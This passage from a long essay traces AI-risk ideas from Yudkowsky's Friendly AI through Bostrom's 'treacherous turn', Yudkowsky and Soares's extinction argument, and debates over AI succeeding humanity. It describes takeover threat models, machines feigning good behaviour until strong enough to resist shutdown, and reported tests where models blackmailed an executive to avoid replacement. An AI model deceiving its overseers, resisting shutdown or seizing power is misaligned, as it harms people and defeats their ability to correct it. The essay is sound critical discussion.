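Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, according to his essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, when he realised that his donor, Atkins, would probably prefer not to die even if life was meaningless. Yudkowsky had assumed that all outcomes would have zero value in that case. He thought it would be wrong to take Atkins's money for a machine that might ignore this preference, so he decided to give the machine a backup morality. He expected this to be a minor repair, but it made him think for the first time about how to write a morality into a program.

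The result was Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. By "Friendly AI" he meant a system that benefits people and doesn't harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He ruled out any safeguard that depended on keeping the machine stupid or misinformed, because it would fail as the machine improved. He also discussed a sceptic's story about a machine that is told to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. People who hear the story know at once that the machine has done something terrible, and Yudkowsky proposed giving the machine whatever they use to make that judgment.

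He was still a utopian who wanted "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". In the book's table of contents, he put a minus sign beside both regulation and relinquishment. Kurzweil's website published a short introduction to his theory, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001). He regarded Friendliness as a sensible precaution against a disaster he did not really expect.

### Why a cleverer machine isn't a kinder one

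Yudkowsky changed his mind while he was trying to write science fiction. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he described a plot device, a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any mind. He compared it with natural selection and human intelligence and saw that all three steer the future towards a narrow range of outcomes, though their skill at steering doesn't determine which outcomes those are.

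For a machine that makes plans, the argument goes like this:

1. The machine has a model that predicts the results of its actions, and a measure that scores those results.
2. It chooses the action with the best predicted score.
3. More intelligence gives it better predictions, but the same results still score well.
4. It has a reason to protect its scoring. A machine that wants paperclips can predict that if it starts to want happiness instead, it will make fewer paperclips.
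5. More matter and energy would help it reach almost any goal, and people are made of matter and use energy.

Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The last step is part of what he called "instrumental convergence".

Yudkowsky then concluded that his 1997 design would have filled the reachable universe with general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use", and left nobody to use them. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that this was when "my childhood technophilia finally broke".

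Some philosophers think the argument underestimates reason. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man seems irrational, and perhaps a superintelligence would likewise see that paperclips aren't worth wanting. This objection has some force, but a chess program keeps pursuing checkmate as it gets stronger, and plenty of people know that cruelty is wrong and are cruel anyway. Even if there are moral truths, a machine could know them all and not be motivated by them. The economist Bryan Caplan, who is much less worried about AI than Yudkowsky, still agreed in a point-by-point reply to him that AIs are not "automatically nice".

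If Yudkowsky is right, Moravec can no longer assume that the machines would be our children in a way that matters, which was what made succession look attractive. Human children are born with brains capable of love and boredom before anyone teaches them anything, while a machine has only what its makers manage to give it. Moravec expected the machines to preserve a record of us because they would find their ancestors interesting, but an interest in one's ancestors is a human trait. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't affect Moravec's forecast that machines will surpass us, but it makes that forecast much more frightening.

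The change also reversed the sum about delay. About 6.3 billion people were alive in 2002. If a year's delay costs 55 million lives, it is worth it as long as it reduces the risk of extinction by more than

55 million ÷ 6.3 billion ≈ 0.9 percentage points.

Yudkowsky could reverse his advice without changing what he cared about, because the advice depended on what he expected a superintelligence to do. Someone who expects any superintelligence to do the right thing sees no risk to reduce and considers delay a pure waste, while someone who expects it to kill everyone should be happy to wait for decades.

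### A future with one thing missing

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky answered people who were content to let machines develop their own values. He wrote that he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thought this would happen only if the machines inherited human values in detail, and that leaving out a single value could ruin everything.

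His main example was boredom. Suppose a machine gives Doreen everything she cares about except variety. It identifies the best afternoon of her life, on a beach with her children, and replays it for her forever. Or suppose it leaves out the idea that feelings should be about something real, so she constantly feels that she has just helped a friend, even though she has no friends. In the worst case, the machine makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them.

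Yudkowsky disagreed with the argument that boredom is useful and so any successful mind would evolve it. He answered that a machine needs to explore only until it has found the best option available, and can then repeat that option forever.

The essay is less convincing about how small an error would be fatal. Yudkowsky said that a full defence rested on three-quarters of his earlier posts, and his examples mostly leave out an entire value. People disagree about values too, but Doreen might find a future run by kindly monks dull without calling it worthless. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defined the claim more carefully, saying that slightly different values lead to importantly different places "when subject to extreme optimization". That condition matters because nobody can push one set of values to the limit if many people and machines share power and have to bargain.

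Much depends on whether a single machine could take over, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008. The institute published their debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that one self-improving AI could leave the rest of the world behind very quickly. Hanson expected many firms to improve together, copying and trading with each other. So far Hanson has been closer, since several companies have stayed within reach of the leader, but the real test of their views will come if AI takes over the work of improving AI.

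Yudkowsky's remaining hope was that someone would get the machine's values right. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, as far as their wants would then agree. This would treat Doreen much better than his 1998 plan, but it still doesn't let her decide. If the machine said that a wiser Doreen would have chosen to be uploaded, she couldn't check.

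### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind

The institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006 and repeated it every year until 2012. Kurzweil, Hofstadter, Max More, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke at the first one, as did the environmental writer Bill McKibben, who disliked the idea of the Singularity. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, also spoke, and he gave the institute more than a million dollars over the years. Yudkowsky had hoped for such Silicon Valley money in 1999, but by the time it came he wanted it for a different purpose.

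Some of the Summits' influence is well documented. Chalmers first presented his 2010 paper on the singularity and uploading at the 2009 Summit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has said that Yudkowsky's writing persuaded him that AI was dangerous, and he later helped found the Future of Life Institute.

The institute's link to DeepMind is only partly documented, and the rest is legend. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010 to build general AI. Legg already knew the institute's ideas. He has said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* convinced him around 2001 that human-level AI was coming, and his name appears among the commenters on Yudkowsky (2008), *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit. Thiel's Founders Fund then became one of DeepMind's first backers, and Google bought the company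 in 2014.

Hassabis tells a much-repeated story about getting into a party at Thiel's house and winning him over by talking about chess, in particular the tension between the bishop and the knight. Since the story comes from Hassabis himself, the conversation probably happened, but nobody can say how much it influenced Thiel's decision to invest. In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping to get DeepMind funded and with being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had no part in DeepMind, so his remark about its funding is hearsay. The records do show that an institute worried about superintelligence let the founders of a company that wanted to build one speak at an event where they could meet a rich investor. DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere, but in 2010 few investors took general AI seriously.

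### The profession's answer

Most computer scientists didn't take it seriously either. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson wrote that he hadn't devoted his life to the singularity because there were vastly easier questions to answer first. If it ever came, he expected "frequent outages and terrible customer service". In 2022 he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel in 2008 to consider the long-term effects of AI. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Margaret Boden and Sebastian Thrun. Thrun had spoken at the first Summit, but none of the members came from the Singularity Institute. In February 2009, 19 of the members met at Asilomar in California, where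 biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

One group looked at fears about the distant future. Another looked at nearer problems, such as privacy and criminals' use of AI. A third looked at law and ethics, including who should pay when an autonomous system causes damage. It also discussed machines that only appear to care about people, which Weizenbaum had worried about since ELIZA.

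Horvitz and Selman's (2009) *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control. The panel's first group suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. But some members wanted research to define an intelligence explosion properly and find out how likely it was. The panel also saw value in better methods for checking what complex systems will do.

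The report describes the panel's opinion but gives very little of the reasoning. It recommends explaining to the public why scientists feel comfortable, but the only reason it comes close to giving is that researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. That is a fair reason not to hurry, but the report doesn't discuss Yudkowsky's main argument, which was about what a superintelligence would want once somebody built it. A commentary that accompanied the 2012 reprint, Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, was even more cheerful and predicted that more and more people would join in, "mostly for happy reasons".

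In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Future of Life Institute, Selman later confirmed how much had depended on the pace of progress. He recalled that the panel had felt "no high urgency" and that the warnings, which came from outside the field, had seemed alarmist. Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because computer vision was finally starting to work. Ng had not changed his, and in 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. By 2025 the subject was respectable enough for AAAI to give it the first in a series of video discussions about its new report on the future of AI research. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) names Horvitz among the speakers, 16 years after Asilomar.

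### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, while researchers were changing their minds. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky influenced him. The two wrote a handbook chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), and *Superintelligence* discusses Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition at length.

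Bostrom turned a set of blog posts and institute papers into a case that academics could argue with. He compared people's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends more on us than on them. His most important addition was the "treacherous turn". A machine with bad goals has reason to behave well while it is weak, because its makers will switch it off if it doesn't. It loses that reason once it is strong enough to stop them, so good behaviour in a laboratory is weaker evidence of good goals than it seems.

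Bostrom also described a rich civilisation of brilliant machines, none of them conscious, which he called a "Disneyland without children". It would satisfy most of Moravec's hopes but still be worthless.

The book quickly reached wealthy readers. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following year he helped found OpenAI.

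### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems by training and can't tell what goals the systems have acquired. Because training rewards behaviour, it may produce drives that lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. For example, people evolved a taste for sugar because it contains energy, then invented sweeteners that contain none. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence would probably also have goals its makers never intended, and that its makers would have no second chance to correct them.

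Their remedy is a worldwide ban that governments would enforce by monitoring chips and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The institute once had doubts about such a ban. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues thought that a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce. It would still be hard to enforce, but Yudkowsky now thinks the alternative is human extinction.

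Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that a book with such a title should be full of evidence and isn't. They run a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer, but the complaint is fair. The book relies heavily on parables and analogies. The idea of a treacherous turn also makes the theory hard to disprove, because bad behaviour confirms it and good behaviour might be a trick. Some direct evidence comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025, in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them. But the same models do what people ask nearly all the time, and we can't infer much about a superintelligence from either fact.

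The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the comparison with evolution, which can't look ahead or inspect its results. Developers can test a model, find bad behavior and train the model again. This advantage depends on their being able to find the bad behavior.

Another objection is that today's chatbots clearly understand human values. Yudkowsky had an early version of this argument with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training machines to value human happiness as shown in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. According to *Magical Categories*, Hibbard retorted that a machine better than people at recognising expressions would not be fooled by these, and accused him of a "preference for drama over reason". Hibbard was right that a clever machine would know the difference, but it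 might still pursue smiley faces if its training had given it that goal. This is less likely with modern systems than it seemed in 2001, because they learn what people value from the same vast body of writing that makes them clever. Nobody has shown that they also learn to care about what people value, or that they would continue to care if nobody could stop them.

The title is also too confident. If the argument has five steps and each is 80% likely, the conclusion is only about 33% likely (0.8⁵). Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that many routes lead to the same disaster, so the probabilities can't simply be multiplied. But even a one-in-three chance of killing everyone would be more than enough reason to stop, so they could have argued for stopping with much less certainty.

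Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks Yudkowsky's record and his motives. It recalls that in 1996 he expected the singularity in 2021, and that he later predicted nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. He was more careful in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he treated 2010 as a deadline to aim for and allowed that nanotechnology might develop more slowly. His poor record on dates is still a good reason to distrust his next one, but it doesn't affect the argument that intelligence and kindness are separate.

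The article also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda, and other critics accuse the whole movement of this. But Yudkowsky has written openly since 1996 about ending death and filling the galaxy with strange new minds. Doreen doesn't have to share those goals to agree with him that nobody should build a machine that might kill her.

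## Page, Sutton and the argument for letting AI succeed humanity

Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the year before he helped to found OpenAI, but he says that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a speciesist. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970 to criticise how people treat animals, and Page applied it to Musk's attitude to machines.

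### What Page said

The best account of the argument is in *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was there. He writes that Page and Musk debated into the small hours at a party in Napa Valley in July 2015, in front of a growing audience. Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Musk asked why he was so confident. Tegmark writes that Page at times accused Musk of being "specieist".

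Other accounts give different dates. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk puts the quarrel at a birthday party in 2013. A Business Insider article, which the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), puts it at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. Musk supposedly answered Page, "I am pro-human, I fucking like humanity, dude." Tegmark's date is more likely to be right, because he was present and published his account two years later. But Musk says he and Page discussed AI dozens or even hundreds of times, so they may have had the same quarrel more than once.

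Musk also told the story under oath in Oakland, California, on 28 April 2026, when he testified in the lawsuit he filed against OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission as a non-profit. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports Musk's testimony that his fears took definite shape at a meeting in 2015, when Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. According to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk said he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page replied that this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

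That is much worse than anything in Tegmark's account, because someone can expect free machines to create a wonderful future without being content for them to kill everybody. Musk left the remark out when he retold the story in an interview with Tablet magazine, released on 1 December 2026 and translated by the Chinese site Huxiu. In that version, Musk insisted that humans must still exist in the future, Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which team Page was on.

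Page doesn't seem to have given his own account in public. The evidence that he used the word is good, since Tegmark heard it too. The evidence that he would have accepted human extinction comes from Musk, who was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and wanted the jury to see him as humanity's defender.

### Did the quarrel create OpenAI?

Roytburg reports that Musk told the court Page's insult was the whole reason OpenAI exists. The dates make this hard to believe. On 25 May 2015, almost two months before the party Tegmark describes, Sam Altman emailed Musk to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman wrote that if somebody was going to build the technology anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. If the quarrel happened in 2013, as Isaacson writes, Musk waited two years to act on it.

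Musk had many other reasons to start a rival to Google. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and he testified that it had all the money, computers and talent in AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Page's remark probably made him more determined, because it suggested that the head of the leading company didn't care enough about human survival. Musk then donated at least $38 million to OpenAI and recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers. He testified that Page never spoke to him again after that, so the friendship seems to have ended because of Sutskever's recruitment rather than their disagreement about humanity's future.

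OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes". Savitt also claimed, according to Courthouse News, that Musk knew early on about plans for a profit-making arm. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk argued that only keeping AI away from people who wanted to make money could stop it from "killing us all", then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit.

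OpenAI gave Google a competitor, and Musk later started another, but the danger he saw in Google remained. A company that wants to slow down has more reason than before to fear that a rival will keep going.

### The biological bootloader

Musk has recently begun to sound more like Page. In August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. In April 2025 Musk wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be such a bootloader. Arena's *The Silicon Man* quotes both posts. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

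*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and concluded that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species.

The post doesn't say what should happen to people once the superintelligence has left for the stars. In the Tablet interview, Musk said that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence millions of times over. He argued that humans should still remain as a last safeguard, because they are well adapted to the Earth and nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. He hoped for a future like the one in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which friendly superintelligences look after people and help them flourish.

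Musk rejects Moravec's advice to bow out, but he has largely given up on people staying in charge. Novak (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* that Musk expects humans to lose control of the world within ten years. In another interview, which Huxiu translated, Musk told Isaacson that superintelligence would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Doreen would survive, perhaps very comfortably, but have no say in anything important. J. D. Bernal described a similar human zoo in 1929.

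### Sutton's four steps

Page never published his argument, but Richard Sutton has made a similar one publicly. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He shared the 2024 Turing Award for this work. Sutton draws heavily on Moravec. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he quoted Moravec on machines as our "mind children" and told people to prepare for succession rather than resist it.

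He gave the argument its neatest form in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel, *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

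Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps of his argument.

People don't agree on how to run the world, but they can still agree to ban one thing. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. That was far easier than giving up superintelligence would be, because manufacturers could switch to substitutes, but it shows that a divided world can sometimes stop doing something profitable. Sutton is also describing the world as it is now, but his argument requires it to stay divided for as long as succession takes.

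The second step is more likely to be wrong about the method than about the result. Developers have already built very capable systems without understanding how intelligence works. Sutton thinks that today's language models are a dead end because they learn from what people have written instead of from their own experience. If he is right, superintelligence will take longer, but his view doesn't rule it out.

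There is also no good reason to think that human brains are as intelligent as anything can be. They had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Chess and Go programs kept improving after they reached the human level. But whether researchers will go further depends on whether anyone stops them, so the third step is only as secure as the first.

Sutton's fourth claim, that the most intelligent beings will gain power, has the biggest gap. The cleverest people in a country are seldom the richest or most powerful, and many of them work for somebody less clever. Stockfish, a free chess program, has been far better than any human for years and owns nothing. Intelligence brings power to a being that has its own aims and the opportunity to pursue them, and people have some control over whether machines get either. Sutton could reasonably reply that the gap in intelligence between a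 professor and a president is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a superintelligence, and chimpanzees have certainly done badly against us. Kulveit and colleagues gave a better argument for his conclusion when they described how competition pushes companies and governments to hand one decision after another to machines, even if no machine tries to take power.

Sutton makes succession look plausible but not inevitable, and he gives no date for it. Doreen needn't worry about succession if it takes 50,000 years, but she might have to live through it at 67 if it takes 15.

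### From "inevitable" to "good"

In the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton goes directly from claiming that nobody can stop AI from succeeding humanity to recommending how people should respond. He suggests viewing AI as something the universe was bound to produce next, and concludes that people should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

That conclusion needs another premise. The most obvious one, that people should embrace whatever is inevitable, is false. Everyone will inevitably die, but people can still wear seat belts, and nobody expects them to be proud of dying. Someone who can't prevent a bad thing may be able to delay it, soften it or protect other people from it.

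The premise could instead be that the successors will make the universe better. That would support the conclusion, but inevitability would then be irrelevant, because we would have a reason to build good successors even if we could choose not to.

Sutton gave Patel several reasons for optimism. In one, he divided the history of the universe into four great stages, running from dust to stars, then planets, then life, and now designed beings. But a later stage isn't necessarily better. In a few billion years, for example, the Sun will scorch the Earth and leave it worse than it is now.

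Sutton also thought people should be proud because evolution only copies intelligence, while researchers will design it and therefore understand it. That would be an achievement, and it might make a successor much safer. But companies don't really understand the systems they train today. If systems like these succeed us, we won't have the understanding he thought we should be proud of.

Sutton said it was "our choice" whether to regard the machines as offspring or as something alien. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, but we would still be very worried about handing power to them. Kinship doesn't guarantee decent behaviour, and if we choose whether to see the machines as kin, we can't infer much from that about what they will do, because they will behave the same way whatever we call them.

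When Sutton said that the present world was pretty bad and that he was open to change, Patel pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. Many Russians had good reason to want the tsar gone, but they would have been wise to ask what would come next.

Sutton's most attractive suggestion was that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", but it fits badly with the rest of his case. If nobody can prevent succession, nobody can consent to it. He could say that each person should be free to refuse an implant or an upload. That freedom would be worth having, but anyone who refused would still lose their share of power when the machines took over. He also said that most people have very little influence over governments now. That is true, but it hardly justifies taking away the influence they have, and it is a reason to give them more.

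In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, tried to explain why such ideas appeal to people who build AI. They want to believe that they are doing good but know that their work might be extremely dangerous. Most of them resolve the tension by telling themselves that the good guys should get there first, or that the risk isn't so high. A few decide instead that replacing humanity would be fine. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that those few are wrong, because a belief that people adopt for comfort can still be true.

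### A worthy successor, acceleration and strange grandchildren

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, welcomes succession for different reasons. He wants people to create a "worthy successor", a machine so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes the symposium Faggella held on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. He asked his guests to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as one torch that carries it. If machines could carry the flame further and have better experiences than ours, he suggested, it would be small-minded to tie all our moral hopes to "23 chromosomes". In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), Shapiro, a blogger who used to hold a similar view, understands Faggella to mean that people have a moral duty to create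 a superior species and then step aside.

Faggella's position is better than Sutton's in one important way, because it requires a machine to be worthy of succeeding humanity. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't qualify. Taken seriously, his test is a reason to go slowly, since nobody today could tell whether a machine had passed it. But it matters a great deal who judges the machine's worthiness, and most people had no chance to take part in Faggella's invitation-only symposium.

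Effective accelerationism (e/acc) appeared in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts online as Based Beff Jezos. He argues that physics drives the universe towards systems that capture and use more and more energy, that intelligence helps them do this, and that people should help by developing AI as fast as possible. He has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". On its website, which Alexander quotes, the movement professes no affinity for biological humans "or even the human mind structure".

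The missing premise is even easier to see here, because a physical tendency isn't a goal that anyone has to share. A forest fire also uses up a great deal of energy, and nobody thinks we should start more of them for that reason.

It is also easy to overestimate how many people want what Verdon wants. Samuel notes that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media biography. But many people use the label simply to show that they dislike regulation, so we can infer very little from it about whether they would like to see humans replaced.

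Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky about self-improving AI, argues more dispassionately that our descendants will differ enormously from us whatever we do. A medieval farmer would probably be appalled by a modern person's religion, marriage and opinions about kings, and the modern person might be just as appalled by people in the year 3000. Hanson regards AIs as another kind of descendant and suspects that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future.

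He is right that strange values alone don't make a successor bad, because by that standard we would also have to condemn our own great-grandchildren. But Doreen didn't displace the farmer, who lived out his life, brought up his children and died long before she was born. When culture changes over 30 generations, each generation can influence the next and object to what it dislikes. An AI that transformed everything in ten years would give nobody that chance, and it could harm people who are alive now.

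| View | Why accept succession? | Must the successor pass a test? | What happens to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | It is inevitable, and a great step for the universe | No, though he hopes change will be voluntary | They may augment themselves or lose power |
| Faggella | A machine could have more valuable experiences | Yes, it must be "worthy" | They step aside |
| Effective accelerationism | Physics favours more intelligence and energy use | No | Their survival isn't a priority |
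| Hanson | All descendants differ from their ancestors | No special test for machines | They may be outcompeted, as earlier cultures were |

### When is it speciesist to prefer people?

Page's accusation deserves a serious answer, because speciesism can be a real fault. The philosopher Peter Singer made the idea famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), arguing that pain matters equally whether a person or a pig feels it. If that is right, it would be odd to discount the pain of a machine that could feel it.

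Suppose Doreen's pharmacy installs an AI that is conscious and suffers badly every night when the staff reset it. She says its suffering doesn't matter because it is only a machine. Page could fairly call her a speciesist. She ought to care about its suffering, and the pharmacy should find another way to run it. But this doesn't imply that the machine should have her house, her job or her life, just as a stranger has no right to her kidneys even though the stranger's pain matters as much as hers.

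Suppose a pharmacy's AI does everything better than Doreen, who works there, but feels nothing. Preferring her survival to the AI's can't be speciesism if the AI has no interests to discount. The accusation works only if the AI is conscious or has interests for some other reason, and doing the job well doesn't give it consciousness or interests.

The best worker need not be the being with the richest inner life. Bostrom explained how competition might lead to his "Disneyland without children", a rich civilisation with nobody there to benefit. Minds that compete fiercely will drop whatever doesn't help them compete, and they might drop consciousness too if it turns out to be unnecessary and to use a lot of resources.

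Alexander raised the same worry. He wrote that, if we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are, but that consciousness may belong to only a few of the many ways to process information. He added that he would find AIs easier to accept as successors if they were distinct individuals. It would also help if they cared about art and philosophy, since even a paperclip maximiser would study physics but would have no use for music.

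The last case varies how the replacement happens. In one version, machines kill 8.3 billion people in an afternoon. In the other, people gradually have fewer children because they prefer other things, and the last human dies at 94 after a happy life. Both end with the same machines and no people, so someone who cares only about which minds exist at the end should see little difference between them, though almost everyone else will see an enormous one.

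The peaceful version would also be very slow. If every couple had one child, the population would halve with each generation, and going from 8.3 billion people to one would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Anyone who expects machines to replace humanity completely within this century must therefore expect it to happen by much worse means than low birth rates.

Alexander tested the intuition by imagining a fleet of aliens on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals, more advanced than us. He bet that even Page would fight for the human side. He thought nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out, and that the rights to life, liberty and property should settle the matter. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force.

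A successionist can agree with nearly all of this. Faggella could say that a machine willing to massacre people wouldn't be worthy, and Sutton could point to his preference for voluntary change. But that is a big concession, because if the successor needs people's consent, the successionist has to accept a refusal.

### Valuable to whom?

Samuel makes a more fundamental objection, arguing that successionists judge humanity from a cosmic standpoint that doesn't exist. She writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us."

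The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related argument in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined benevolent and superior aliens who concluded that the universe would go better without humans. He thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?", which is almost exactly what Musk asked Page.

The successionists' best answer is that a conscious machine would be valuable to itself in the same way that Samuel says we are valuable to ourselves. Loyalty to one's own kind also has an ugly history; slave owners, for example, were very loyal to theirs. Both points are fair, and they show that people shouldn't torture conscious machines or treat them as worthless, but they don't show that people must make way for them. A mother does nothing wrong by feeding her own child before a stranger's, though she would if she stole the stranger's food. Refusing to die for a machine is much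 more like feeding one's own child first.

Suppose we grant the cosmic standpoint anyway, and do the sum as a successionist might. Let the whole human future on Earth be worth 1. A machine civilisation spread through space would be worth 1,000 if it is conscious and nothing if it isn't, and we think there is a 10% chance that it is. Replacing humanity with machines is then worth, on average,

0.1 × 1,000 = 100,

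which looks like an overwhelming case for replacement. But the machines don't need the Earth. It receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and the galaxy has more than 100 billion other stars. Leaving the planet to people would cost the machines almost nothing, so the average value of having both is about

0.1 × 1,000 + 1 = 101.

Keeping people is the better choice even on figures that value machines a thousand times more highly, and it guards against the 90% chance that the machines are not conscious. A successionist who wants people to disappear needs another reason, such as a belief that people would hold the machines back or spoil the planet. Yudkowsky gave strong reasons to doubt that real machines would leave the Earth alone.

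Samuel concedes to successionists the important point that humans have always changed, and she doesn't expect people to look the same in a million years. She rejects the version of humanism that treats our present form as sacred, and she wants a new one that helps us decide which changes to welcome and which to refuse. Asking whether a change benefits the people it happens to would be a good start. By that test, we would welcome a treatment that gave Doreen another 30 healthy years and refuse a cosmic triumph that left her dead.

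### How many people want succession?

No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers or the public whether they want AI to replace humanity. Samuel says successionism is "not a fringe view", and she met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium. One researcher from a major AI company told her it would be all right if humans didn't survive, because the human spirit would live on in AI that had learnt from human writing. But people who attend a symposium on worthy successors are hardly typical of their colleagues, and they don't all agree with the host. One speaker, former member of Congress Brad Carson, told the room he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

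The writer Ruxandra Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, a figure Williams (2026) repeats in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. This is one person's estimate, and it doesn't measure support for replacing humans, because handover means giving AI lasting authority while humans go on living. The labels also make support hard to count. Torres complains that "successionism", a term used by both Samuel and the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, leaves out people who want humans to turn themselves into something else. Depending on the definition, a count might include or exclude Kurzweil.

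Torres claims that practically all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by digital beings, but cites no poll. The nearest evidence is a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber of how about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States think about human extinction. Most thought that humanity should prevent it. They were less inclined to see it as much worse than a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, mainly because they focused on the people who would die. This suggests that a successionist's promise of a glorious future without us wouldn't address most people's main concern about extinction.

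## Critics who read the movement as a religion or an ideology

Some critics focus more on why people hope machines will surpass humans than on whether machines will do so. They trace the hope to Christianity, the habits of computer scientists or the eugenics movement. These histories can explain why a belief spread, but they don't make it false.

### Eden and the apocalypse

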